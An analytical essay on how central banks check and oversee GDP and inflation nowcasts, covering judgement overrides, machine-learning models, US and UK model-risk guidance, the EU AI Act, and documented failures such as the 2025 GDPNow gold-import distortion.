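Michl also co-wrote the blog post that evaluates the bank's GDP nowcasts, according to the CNB's *Governor's speeches and interviews*. It would be better for someone else to judge when the model has outperformed the economists.

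Arce and colleagues suggest that flexible models may reduce the need for judgement, especially judgement that makes up for weaknesses in older models. For example, an economist might raise a linear model's forecast because firms pass on large cost increases faster than small ones. A forest can learn this pattern if its data include large cost increases. Economists also adjust forecasts for facts the data don't yet contain, such as a tax change due in January, and a more flexible model doesn't replace those adjustments. The ECB still surveys its staff for their assessment of the risks.

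The main argument for keeping people involved is that they have this outside knowledge. The commentary *Beyond the numbers* calls central bank decisions "hardly algorithmic" because policymakers draw on current, informal information about the context. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) likewise describes judgement as a way to account for official announcements and unexpected events that models may miss.

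But people don't reliably foresee events that have no precedent in the data. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecasts. The Bank attributes about half of the error to the rise in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which its economists could hardly have predicted. After the peak, though, its forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low. Economists also have less of an advantage in knowing the context than they once did. A language model with web search can read about a strike or a tax change as soon as they can, but it usually doesn't have what people tell the bank in private.

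In October 2026 Jason Furman, who was the top White House economist under Barack Obama, told Axios that, given the choice between 20 economists who had or were working towards doctorates and today's AI systems, "I would somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems" (Irwin 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). He said people would still attend meetings and talk to journalists and Congress. Furman had just built a website of economic data and analysis in his spare time, mostly with Claude, and had used OpenAI's Codex to cross-check it. The website includes a tool that scores how strongly each Fed official leans towards higher or lower interest rates.

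Furman proposes using more AI to oversee AI. He said that with agents that check facts, the output is "completely reliable", and that worries about invented facts are out of date or come from incompetent use. Cross-checking with another company's model is sensible, since the two are less likely to make the same mistake. But correct facts can still support a bad forecast, as happened in June 2022, when networks built on accurate data attributed most of the rise in trend inflation to a tight labour market. Irwin thinks AI's ability to do economic analysis has far outpaced anyone's understanding of how to oversee it.

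Furman's plan would also leave officials defending numbers that none of them had worked out. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, accepts that AI systems forecast well. On ForecastBench, a test of predictions about public events, the best specialised AI systems score 68.8 and the typical "superforecaster", a person with a proven record, scores 68.9, though the two groups answered different questions in different years. But Harford argues that forecasting is also useful because it makes experts and decision makers think through an uncertain future together. This seems right for a rate-setting committee, because members who have argued about why wages might slow are better placed to notice if wages don't slow.

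### What a useful override looks like

A central bank can partly answer this question for itself by recording its adjustments. In his 2024 review of the Bank of England, Bernanke warned that ad hoc adjustments may hide deeper faults in a model, and recommended keeping detailed records of the adjustments. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) quotes a further recommendation that staff regularly discuss variables whose forecasts depend mostly on judgement and meet rate-setters to consider whether "faulty judgements" call for a change of approach.

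A useful record of an override includes the model's estimate, the size of the change and the reason for it, all written down before the outcome is known. Here is an invented example for quarterly growth.

| Reason for the change | Model | Change | Final forecast | Outcome | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers buying early before a tax rise | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
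| Strike in the latest data has ended | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Estimate seems too low | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Exporters report weak orders | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

The gain is the model's absolute error minus the final forecast's. On average the changes cut the error from 0.175 to 0.125 points, and the only one that did harm had no real reason behind it. The bank can also ask whether the changes were the right size:

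*outcome − model = b × change*

The best-fitting *b* here is 0.61. The economists adjusted the estimates in roughly the right direction, but changes about 60% as large would have been more accurate. Four quarters are too few to prove anything, so a bank would need years of entries or many variables. It should also enter a zero whenever staff reviewed the estimate and left it alone. Otherwise the record would omit the quarters in which they should have changed the estimate but didn't.

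Getting the model's own estimate takes some work because last quarter's adjustments are often still in the model. Angelini and colleagues propose a common protocol for removing them. Of the 24 banks in their survey, eleven regularly report some form of judgement to the people they advise, and the French and Italian central banks also examine afterwards how judgement contributed to their errors. Many of the others can only infer judgement from the part of a revision that remains after subtracting the effects of new data and assumptions. They often label this remainder "other", and it may also include changes to the model itself.

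The Bank of England has gone furthest in letting outsiders compare its official forecasts with the raw models, because Abiry and colleagues have published their evaluation software and a dataset of about two million records. But the differences also reflect other influences, including the Bank's other models, so the comparison can't show whether a particular override improved the forecast. The Czech National Bank could judge individual overrides of its GDP nowcast more easily, because its live comparison needs both the forest model's unadjusted estimate and the economists' figure for every quarter since 2023. Adding a written reason for each difference would take an economist a few minutes a quarter.

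## Which rules apply to these models?

The most detailed guidance on checking models is for commercial banks. When a lender uses a model to price loans or work out how much capital it needs, supervisors expect it to test the model, document it and have independent experts review it. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have both published such guidance for the banks they supervise, but it doesn't cover the forecasts their own economists prepare for interest rate decisions. Central banks write their own rules for those forecasts, and few publish them.

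### The American guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, long the standard text on model risk management, in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such theory.

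How closely a bank should check a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank can often measure it, for instance by the value of the loans the model prices. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank as riskier. The bank may only need to identify an immaterial model, watch its performance and notice if people start using it for something more important.

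Material models need effective challenge by independent experts, from the first design through to routine use. They also need fuller validation, which has three parts. Take a model that predicts which borrowers will default:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design, such as the choice of data and the assumptions about why borrowers default. Reviewers needn't insist on a theory. For some models it is more practical to measure how much each input matters, or to compare the results with another model's.
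- Outcome analysis compares predicted defaults with actual ones. If the errors go beyond limits that the bank set earlier, it may have to adjust or rebuild the model.
- Monitoring means watching for changes in customers, products or markets that could make an accurate model unreliable.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If the need is urgent, a bank can use the model earlier, as long as it tells users about the limitations and adds safeguards. Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing, detailed enough to judge the risk of each model and of all of them together. They should also check models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor withholds the code or the data.

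SR 26-2 is weaker than the 2011 guidance in ways that matter for public institutions. The 2011 guidance counted poor strategic decisions and damage to a bank's reputation as model risk. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", although its introduction also mentions flawed decisions. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no interval. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

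A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Other kinds of machine learning remain covered. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies said they would soon ask banks about their use of AI. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that bankers would have to sort out the difficult problems themselves.

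The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with an executive order published that October. Examiners are to classify uses by the harm a failure could do, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A language model that proposes a nowcast for an economist to review would probably rank low on such a scale.

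### The British version

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has its own guidance, *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), which took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model underperforms. In several places, the guidance sets higher expectations than the American text.

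| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms allowed to calculate capital requirements with their own models |
| Harm that counts | Financial | Also legal breaches and damage to reputation |
| Generative AI | Left out | Covered if it meets the definition of a model |
| Person in charge | Clear roles, no specific post | At least one named senior manager |
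| Inventory | Models in use or under development | Also retired models |
| Judgement | Test it against outcomes | Independent review of adjustments to a model's output |
| Regular check | No set interval | Self-assessment at least once a year |

The British definition of a model is wider than the American one, which requires a quantitative estimate, because the PRA wanted to include AI systems that output a recommendation or a label. Validators should have had no part in developing the model and no stake in its approval.

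Some of these provisions would suit central banks well. The PRA expects firms to guard against automatic updates that are each minor but add up to a large, untested change. The Czech inflation forest resets its weights every month, so it carries this risk. Few central banks record their overrides, and independent review of adjustments would make this a normal duty. An inventory of retired models would show which nowcasts a bank had tried and dropped.

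SS1/23 has changed little since 2023. From 16 April 2026, the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) extended the use of SS1/23 to firms' yearly self-assessments of their stress test models, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) also added a sentence stating that the PRA's expectations "are not conditions for internal model approval". Firms need the PRA's permission to use their own capital models, but they don't have to satisfy SS1/23 to get it.

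Regulated firms seem content with the guidance. At three meetings in late 2025, summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several participants called it pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But several also thought traditional validation would stop working as generative and agentic AI spread, because such validation depends on understanding how inputs lead to outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. The attributions for inflation models changed with a network's design, which is a good reason for the same shift in nowcasting.

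### What central banks ask of themselves

The closest thing to a common standard is the BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), by a group representing the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States. It is not binding. The group advises central banks to adapt the "three lines of defence", a way of dividing responsibility for risk that many already use. For a nowcast, the economists who build and run the model would be the first line, testing it and watching for shifts in the data that could make it less accurate. The second line, usually a risk department, sets the method for assessing risks and challenges the economists' assessment. Internal auditors are the third line and independently examine whether the arrangements work.

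The group also recommends ten actions. A central bank should set up an AI committee with members from different fields, agree on principles, write a framework, keep an inventory of AI tools and map who uses them or could benefit from them. It should then assess risks and controls, monitor the tools, report incidents to the committee, train staff and keep revising the framework.

These are sensible steps for a bank buying chatbots, but they help little with a forecast. Monitoring should cover "performance", but each bank must decide what counts as good performance for a model that produces four results a year. The group doesn't specify data vintages or a benchmark to beat. It also suggests that central banks start with AI in processes that aren't critical, but ECB staff were already using their inflation forest to prepare rate decisions two years before this advice appeared.

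The second line may also struggle to check these models. A risk department that can assess a cloud contract or a data leak may not employ anyone who can question the settings of a random forest. The people with that skill usually work in the economics department, often alongside those who built the model.

The Irving Fisher Committee's survey of late 2024 suggests that many central banks had not yet taken the first few actions. Araujo and colleagues report that 32% of the 60 respondents had no policy on AI, 33% were drafting one, 30% had one for internal use, and 5% had made theirs public. About half of the respondents in emerging economies had no dedicated guidelines, while most in advanced economies had at least begun to write some.

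Individual departments ran 68% of the AI projects in the survey, and a dedicated unit ran 20%. Departments know what they need, but a bank organised this way may not have a complete list of its own models. The precautions central banks had taken mostly concerned data. Three quarters restricted the use of AI tools, often to protect confidentiality, and respondents ranked privacy and cyber security as their greatest concerns. Such rules would cover an economist who pasted secret figures into a public chatbot, but a random forest that runs on the bank's own computers and uses published statistics could produce poor forecasts without breaking any of them.

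Forecasting models probably fall within most of these policies. The BIS group uses the OECD's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The group's list of uses starts with economic analysis and forecasting, with GDP nowcasting as the leading example. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada belong to the group. At the Bank of England, Benford counted inflation forecasting among the Bank's AI projects. An internal policy along these lines would cover a random forest, though it might only require listing the model in the inventory.

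### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, applies to public bodies, including EU institutions such as the ECB. Its definition of AI closely follows the OECD's, so it covers a random forest that predicts GDP. It probably doesn't cover a simple regression such as the ECB's bridge equation, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude basic statistical methods.

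Being covered by the Act has few consequences for these models, however. Most of the Act's duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, concern "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. The list includes hiring, policing, border control and scoring people's creditworthiness, but not economic forecasting. As adopted in 2024, the Act still required organisations to see that staff who work with AI understand it. It also required them to disclose that AI had generated a published text on a matter of public interest, unless a person had reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. Systems that exist only for scientific research are exempt.

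The EU AI Act regulates models used to decide whether one person gets a loan much more strictly than models that help set the interest rate for some 350 million people. The Act is mainly concerned with harm to people's safety and rights, and nowcasts aren't used to make decisions about individuals. A central bank therefore can't cite compliance with the Act as evidence that anyone has checked its forecasts. The Act doesn't apply to the nowcasts that the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada and the Federal Reserve make for their own use.

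### Dependence on vendors

The American agencies count data, as well as complete models, as vendor products. This matters for nowcasting because central banks have long relied on private surveys such as S&P Global's PMI. If S&P Global changed the survey's sample or questions, as it could, any nowcast that uses the index would change too.

Language models increase a bank's dependence on vendors, since the bank sees neither the training data nor the reasons for an update. The BIS group warns that a provider can change its terms without notice, and that a customer with only one or two possible suppliers has little bargaining power. The PRA accepts that vendors needn't disclose trade secrets, but it expects documentation detailed enough for a firm to validate its own use of the model. That use is narrow for a text-derived indicator, and a bank can test it without the vendor's help by rescoring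 old comments.

Replacing a vendor can be harder than checking one. Participants at the Bank of England's meetings expected switching vendors to become more difficult as firms build AI models into agents that run their core processes. A nowcasting team could switch more easily because it needs only a score for each comment. It could have a second company's model score the same comments from the start, so that it has a replacement with a known history if the first model becomes unavailable.

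### One nowcast, checked against SR 26-2

Suppose a central bank voluntarily follows the American guidance. Its random forest nowcasts quarterly GDP growth from 40 monthly series. One of these is the share of survey comments that report falling demand, as labeled by a vendor's language model. Rate-setters receive an estimate that gives equal weight to the forest and three other models.

The forest counts as a model, but the status of the text indicator depends on how the bank produces it.

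| How the bank scores the comments | Under SR 26-2 | Under SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words from a list | Probably not a model | Probably not a model, but needs documented controls |
| Classifier trained on labelled sentences | Model | Model |
| Language model with a written instruction | Outside the guidance | Model |

A bank that replaced its classifier with a language model would therefore move the indicator outside the American guidance just as the indicator became harder to check. But the agencies say banks should use their own risk management to choose controls for such tools, so the gap needn't be a problem for a careful bank.

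The next difficulty is judging whether the model is material. If the forest's estimate is 0.4 points too high, its weight of one quarter makes the combined estimate 0.1 points too high, and the bank believes that output is 0.1% larger than it is. According to a rule of thumb from the economist John Taylor, a central bank should raise its rate by half a point for each 1% by which output exceeds its sustainable level. The error would therefore add 0.05 points to the rate, a fifth of a normal quarter-point step, so by this measure the model looks immaterial.

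But the other three models may also use industrial production. If a faulty figure makes all four models' estimates 0.4 points too high, the combined estimate is also 0.4 points too high, and the rule adds 0.2 points to the rate, almost a full step. Under the American guidance, banks should assess aggregate risk, including the risk from models that rely on the same data or assumptions. A central bank could adopt this part unchanged, and it is more useful here than assessing the forest alone.

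The guidance's definition of harm is the part that fits central banks least well. If the central bank kept its rate a quarter of a point too high for three months, borrowers with €1 trillion of variable-rate debt would pay about €625 million more. Lenders would receive that money, so the financial losses and gains would largely cancel out, and the lost jobs and output wouldn't appear in the central bank's accounts. A commercial bank can rank its models by the money at stake, but a central bank would do better to consider how far a model could move the interest rate and how soon official figures would reveal the mistake. That usually takes weeks for a GDP nowcast and much longer for a forecast of inflation a year ahead.

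Outcome analysis also works less well for GDP nowcasts than for loan models. A lender with 10,000 similar loans and an expected default rate of 2% would notice within a year if the true rate were 2.5%. If borrowers default independently, chance typically moves the yearly rate by only about 0.14 percentage points. A central bank gets too few GDP figures to do the same, and limits on acceptable error would either set off false alarms or miss real faults. It therefore has to rely more on backtests with data vintages and on reviewing the model's design.

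The guidance on design suits the forest well because it lets reviewers use benchmarks and measures of each input's importance in place of economic theory. They could compare the forest with the bank's factor model and agree in advance how extreme the data must be before economists stop using the forest. The exception for urgent use would also help, since a central bank could have used it in March 2020 to bring in a new model within days, tell the committee what was still untested, and validate the model later.

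Effective challenge is harder to arrange. A large commercial bank can keep its validators in a separate department with its own reporting line, but a small central bank may employ only a few people who understand the forest model, all of them close colleagues. One of them would need unusual standing to reject a model that the governor had helped to write, as happened at the Czech National Bank.

### Should an outsider have the final say?

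In banking, some models already need outside approval. A British bank can't use its own models to calculate capital requirements until the PRA agrees, because a model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold less capital. This argument doesn't apply directly to a central bank, which doesn't profit from a low nowcast. But rate-setters can be attached to their views of the economy, and a governor who wants high interest rates may see more merit in a model that predicts high inflation.

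Another argument for compulsory review is that a bank that chooses when to review its models can put off reviewing the ones it favours. The 2024 outside reviews of forecasting at the Czech National Bank and the Bank of England were useful, but each bank arranged its own.

Central bank independence is the most serious objection to outside review. EU law forbids the ECB and the national central banks to take instructions from governments or any other body when they carry out their tasks. A reviewer who could ban a model might influence interest rates without having been given that power, and a government that chose the reviewer might prefer one who favoured models with low inflation forecasts. These arguments against a veto have much less force against a reviewer who can only examine the code, run tests and publish the results. The Federal Reserve accepted outside advice of this kind in 2012,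 when it set up a council of academics to advise on how it checks the models in its stress tests of commercial banks.

Speed is a weaker objection to compulsory review, since review can follow first use, as SR 26-2 allows. A single input matters little, which is a good reason not to examine every nowcast, but errors that several models share can still affect a rate decision. Compulsory review might also backfire. If it applied only to models that staff use to prepare decisions, a bank could avoid it by calling a model experimental and consulting it anyway.

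A workable rule would require an outside review, say every five years, of any model whose output reaches the rate-setting committee, and would make the bank publish the findings and its reply. The bank would still choose its own models. The ECB's inflation forest would need a review today. Its GDP forest is borderline because ECB economists have described it both as experimental and as part of the toolkit, and someone outside the ECB would have to decide which description was right.

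## How have nowcasts gone wrong, and who noticed?

The best documented recent failures of nowcasts are American. The New York Fed stopped publishing its model for two years because of the pandemic, gold shipments made the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow predict a slump in early 2025, and a government shutdown that autumn cut off the data that most nowcasts use. These models use conventional statistics rather than machine learning, but the same faults could occur in a random forest or a language model, where they would often be harder to see.

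### The New York Fed's two-year pause

The New York Fed launched its Staff Nowcast in April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021. In its notice, quoted in MNI's *NY Fed Nowcast Report Suspension*, the bank blamed pandemic uncertainty and volatile data for "a number of challenges" to the model. The bank found the fault itself, but slowly. It had stopped updating its estimates of r-star, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, on 30 November 2020 because of the same volatility in GDP, according to a New York Fed press release (2023), but it kept the nowcast running for about nine more months.

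The methods that estimate a factor model's weights usually give each movement influence roughly in proportion to its square, so a month with a movement 20 times the normal size counts as much as 400 ordinary months. The old model used only the latest 15 years of data, or 180 months, so a single month like April 2020 could outweigh all the others combined and distort the weights for years.

The version the bank launched on 8 September 2023 lets the normal size of a shock change over time and treats rare extremes as outliers. If one series starts producing large errors, the model treats them as noise in that series. It also has an extra factor that operates only from March to September 2020, and it is trained on all the data back to 1985.

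Even the rebuilt model struggled in its builders' reconstruction of 2020. In early May, after employers reported 20.2 million fewer jobs, its nowcast of annualised second-quarter growth fell to −143.1%. That is impossible, because growth would be −100% if the economy stopped producing anything. The final estimate recovered to −36.6%, and the New York Fed presented the episode as a sign of the model's flexibility. The reconstruction also benefited from hindsight, because it introduced the pandemic factor on 1 April 2020, before anyone had designed one.

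The results for more ordinary quarters are not reassuring either. The mean squared errors that Almuzara and colleagues report imply that the rebuilt model's final nowcast typically missed by about 1.1 points from 2006 to 2019, and by 2.8 points from late 2020 to early 2023. For the first two quarters of 2022, it would have predicted growth of 4.1% and 1.9%, but the first official figures were −1.4% and −0.9%. Before the pandemic, the old model's typical miss was 1.2 points, which is barely worse. Almuzara and colleagues give no errors for the old model after 2019, so outsiders can't tell how much two years of work improved the model in the conditions that had broken it.

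### Gold that looked like a recession

On 28 February 2025 GDPNow's estimate of first-quarter growth fell from 2.3% to −1.5%, and on 3 March it fell to −2.8%. Nearly all of the February drop came from net exports (exports minus imports), whose contribution to growth fell from −0.41 to −3.70 percentage points. The Overshoot (2025), an economics newsletter, pointed out that an early trade report that morning had shown imports of "industrial supplies" up 33% in a month. Gold owners had been moving bars to New York in case new tariffs covered them, and the trade statistics count gold bars as industrial supplies.

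Gold imports should not have lowered GDP. Statisticians add up spending and subtract imports, because some of the spending goes on foreign goods. When a household buys an imported car, consumption and imports rise by the same amount and GDP stays the same. But the BEA doesn't count gold bought as a store of wealth as consumption or investment, so if the gold remains in the import figure, nothing offsets it, and importing 5 units lowers measured GDP by 5.

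| | Before | Cars | Gold, uncorrected | Gold, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 70 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Investment, including inventories | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Government | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exports | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Imports | −10 | −15 | −15 | −10 |
| GDP | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

The method in BEA's *Net Exports of Goods and Services* avoids the error by replacing gold in the trade figures with the gap between how much gold the country produces and how much its industry uses. GDPNow made no such correction, which had seldom mattered. In all of 2021, the country exported $31.5 billion of gold and imported $25.7 billion, so the two nearly cancelled out. In January 2025 alone, it imported $32.6 billion. The Atlanta Fed (2025) calculated that if March had matched January and February, gold imports would have run $22.2 billion a month above their fourth-quarter average.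 That is roughly 0.9% of GDP, or 3.6 points of annualised growth. The distortion in the nowcast was a little over half that size, partly because the model forecast lower gold imports for March.

Outsiders noticed the problem within days. On 3 March the blog Calculated Risk (2025), in *A Comment on GDPNow*, attributed the fall in the estimate to the surge in imports, especially gold. In *How Did Gold Imports Exacerbate the Huge Decline in GDPNow Nowcast?*, another blogger, Mish, published an email exchange with Patrick Higgins, the Atlanta Fed economist who built the model. Mish had asked why the estimate for inventories hadn't moved when so many goods had arrived. Higgins replied that the BEA adjusted for gold but GDPNow didn't, and gave the page numbers of the BEA's rule.

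Official confirmation came only with the full trade report on 6 March, because the early one gives only broad categories. Even the full report was confusing, because its main gold series leaves out most bars. These appear under "finished metal shapes", and a separate BEA table adds them back. In its account, the Atlanta Fed admits to "early difficulties" in finding the surge. Yet Swiss customs data showed $17.2 billion of gold going to the United States that January, compared with less than $400 million in each of the first two months of 2024. Those data often come out a week or more before the early trade report, so the explanation may well have been public before the nowcast fell.

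On 6 March the Atlanta Fed began publishing a second version of GDPNow that excluded gold. Until then it had changed the code in the middle of a quarter only once, in 2020. The gold-adjusted version became the standard model on 30 April. It ignores the industrial supplies line in the early trade report, because nobody can separate the gold from the steel and chemicals until the full report arrives. This keeps gold out of the estimate but also leaves out some useful information for about a week each month.

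The correction removed half of the error.

| | First-quarter growth | Contribution of inventories, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original GDPNow, 29 April | −2.7% | 0.30 |
| Gold-adjusted GDPNow, 29 April | −1.5% | 0.30 |
| First official estimate, 30 April | −0.3% | 2.25 |

Higgins (2025) showed in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* that inventories were the largest remaining problem. BEA statisticians had adjusted the March inventory figures because so many imports had come in, and a model could not have predicted that adjustment. Higgins cites an estimate that it added 1.2 points to growth. If so, the official figure would otherwise have been about −1.5%, the same as the gold-adjusted nowcast. The match was partly luck, because errors elsewhere offset the rest of the inventory error.

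Quartz's *The U.S. economy contracted sharply to start 2025* (2025) reported a third official GDP estimate of −0.5%, so GDPNow got the direction right. That shouldn't count for much, because consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew by 3.0%, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2025 (Advance Estimate)* (2025). Anyone who took the −2.7% nowcast as the start of a recession would have misread the economy.

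The repair has also made GDPNow's record look better. Higgins finds that its final nowcasts missed by an average of 0.65 percentage points from the start of 2021 to early 2025, compared with 0.51 before the pandemic. That average uses the gold-adjusted figure for the first quarter of 2025, when the original model went wrong. With the original model, which was still the standard one on 29 April, the average over those 17 quarters would be about 0.72.

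### The autumn without data

A government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 halted most federal statistics. Zhao and colleagues point out that four of the five regional Fed nowcasts rely almost entirely on public government data, so all four lost inputs at once. The fifth, the Chicago Fed's unemployment forecast, also uses private sources.

The Atlanta Fed kept to its calendar but skipped updates when there was no new data. Its 7 October update used a single private business survey. Between 1 October and 6 November, the third-quarter estimate stayed between 3.8% and 4.0%, mostly because data was lacking. The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* listed the missing releases. Without those notes, readers could not have told whether the economy was steady or the model lacked data. After the data returned, the final nowcast was 3.5%. The official figure was 4.3%, so the early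 November estimate was closer than the final one, though with only one quarter that is probably chance.

The first nowcast for the fourth quarter, normally due at the end of October, came on 23 December. On 8 January 2026, after delayed trade figures arrived, the estimate jumped from 2.7% to 5.4%. In *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?*, the financial analyst Jill Cetina suspected metals again, arguing that exports of gold, silver, platinum and palladium were inflating the estimate and that people at the Davos summit were quoting it as proof of a strong economy. GDPNow already excluded gold by then, so only the other three metals could have inflated it. Cetina also wrote that the BEA doesn't adjust for those metals, although it had removed silver bars from imports in early 2025.

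The final nowcast was 3.0%, and the first official figure was 1.4%. The estimated contribution of net exports had shrunk from 1.97 points to 0.02 by the final nowcast, so an inflated trade figure probably doesn't explain the whole miss. The Atlanta Fed's commentary doesn't give a cause.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics never published a consumer price report for October 2025, and in December it released price levels for November but, for most series, no monthly changes. The Cleveland Fed's model needs monthly changes as inputs. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) explains that the bank used the model's own estimate for October and attributed the rest of the price change since September to November.

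Suppose the price index was 100.0 in September and 100.5 in November, and the model had estimated a rise of 0.2% for October. The October level becomes 100.2, and the implied rise in November is 0.3%. If prices had really risen by 0.4% in October, the November figure should have been 0.1%. The two-month total is right either way, but the model's error for October creates an equal and opposite error for November, and both figures go into later nowcasts as if they were data. For the Cleveland Fed's median inflation measure, staff instead gave both months the same change, which would be 0.25% in this example. Both choices are defensible. The bank said that the filled-in figures depend on the model and are not official.

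Caution about a nowcast is easy to lose once the figure circulates. Fox Business' *Shutdown delays October inflation report* (2025) gave October inflation as 2.96%, attributed to the Cleveland Fed nowcast, in place of the usual official number. Nobody will be able to check that nowcast's accuracy, because there is no official October figure to compare it with.

The Fed cut interest rates on 29 October while some official data were delayed. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair during the shutdown, compared the lack of data to "driving in the fog". But he opened that day's press conference by saying that the public and private data still available suggested little change in the outlook since September, according to MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell's Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025). He opened the 10 December press conference in almost the same words, according to the Federal Reserve's official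 *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025). "Available data" could include nowcasts, private surveys or payroll records, so it isn't clear from the phrase whether any model influenced the committee.

### Why machine learning would hide the same faults

An estimate of −143% is obviously wrong. But a random forest can't predict values outside the range of outcomes in its training data, so its estimate in 2020 would have looked plausible until the official figure came out weeks later.

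The gold episode would probably have been harder to detect in a random forest nowcast. GDPNow adds up the same 13 components as the BEA, so anyone could see that net exports had caused the fall and ask why. A forest has no rule that subtracts imports and learns only how imports and growth have moved in the past. Both rise in most expansions, so the gold imports might have raised its estimate slightly, as strong demand would. Bloggers wrote to GDPNow's author when its estimate fell to −1.5%, but a rise from, say, 2.3% to 2.6% would have looked like good news. If the bank later retrained the forest on early 2025 without removing the gold, the distortion would also remain in its training data.

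Most machine learning models also need a value for every input, so somebody has to fill the gaps, and the estimate doesn't show how. A language model with web search may fill them on its own. Zhao and colleagues checked that their models could find real data by letting them continue for five days after an official release, and the estimates settled on the published figure. But a model searching for October's inflation rate might have found the 2.96%, which was one bank's nowcast, and used it as a fact.

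### Why no machine learning failure is as well known

Some of the clearest published examples of machine learning errors on inflation come from tests on past data. The Czech forest's range missed much of the 2021–2023 surge, and Montes-Galdón's networks overstated the role of employment in June 2022. Neither model was being used to advise a committee at the time. Outsiders have a much harder time establishing whether a machine learning model or a text-derived indicator has ever misled rate-setters.

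One reason is that there has been little opportunity for such failures. The ECB's inflation forest hasn't faced a shock like that of 2022 since staff adopted it. Another is that the public would struggle to trace its errors, because they would see only a staff projection that turned out wrong. A central bank that discovered such a mistake would have no general duty to publish it, and the BIS group advises reporting AI incidents to an internal committee.

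The faults in American nowcasts are well known partly because the regional Feds publish so much. The Atlanta Fed releases every GDPNow estimate with a commentary and a spreadsheet, and its economist answered a blogger's email. The ECB has shown only selected runs of its forest model. A short list of public failures is therefore weak evidence of how reliable machine learning nowcasts are. The ECB could make the list more informative by publishing every run of the model, with its date, once the staff projection that run informed is out.

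## Who answers when a forecast misleads a decision?

Deciding who should answer means separating three failures: a bad forecast, a bad decision based on a good forecast, and a good forecast that policy made untrue. A wrong forecast doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 is the best case to study. Central banks missed it by a wide margin and published explanations, and two of them let outsiders examine their forecasting. The banks used conventional models and judgement, so the case shows how responsibility works without the complications of machine learning.

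### Three failures

In these invented examples, the inflation target is 2% and staff forecast inflation two years ahead on the assumption that interest rates don't change.

| What happened | Forecast | Committee's decision | Inflation | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad forecast | 2% | Hold rates | 4% | 2 points too low |
| Bad decision | 4% | Hold rates | 4% | None |
| Policy worked | 3% | Raise rates | 2% | 1 point too high |

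In the last row, the "error" of one point is the policy working. Anyone who judged these banks by their forecast errors would give the best mark to the committee that expected 4% inflation and did nothing. (Holding rates could still be right, for example if the committee expected a brief price shock to fade without a recession.)

Central banks can separate the effect of policy from a mistake by running the model again with the interest rate that the committee actually set. Suppose that the rerun gives 2.3%:

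*outcome − forecast = (outcome − rerun) + (rerun − forecast)*

*2.0 − 3.0 = (2.0 − 2.3) + (2.3 − 3.0) = −0.3 − 0.7*

Policy explains 0.7 points of the miss, and the staff have 0.3 points left to account for. But this split is only as reliable as the model's estimate of how strongly interest rates affect inflation. In *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, ECB economists Angelini, Darracq Pariès and Zimic (2025) estimate that inflation at the end of 2024 would have been 0.7 points higher if rates had stayed on the path assumed in December 2021. Their estimate rises to 2 points if people had also stopped believing in the inflation target. A bank that wanted to excuse an old forecast could pick whichever figure suited it.

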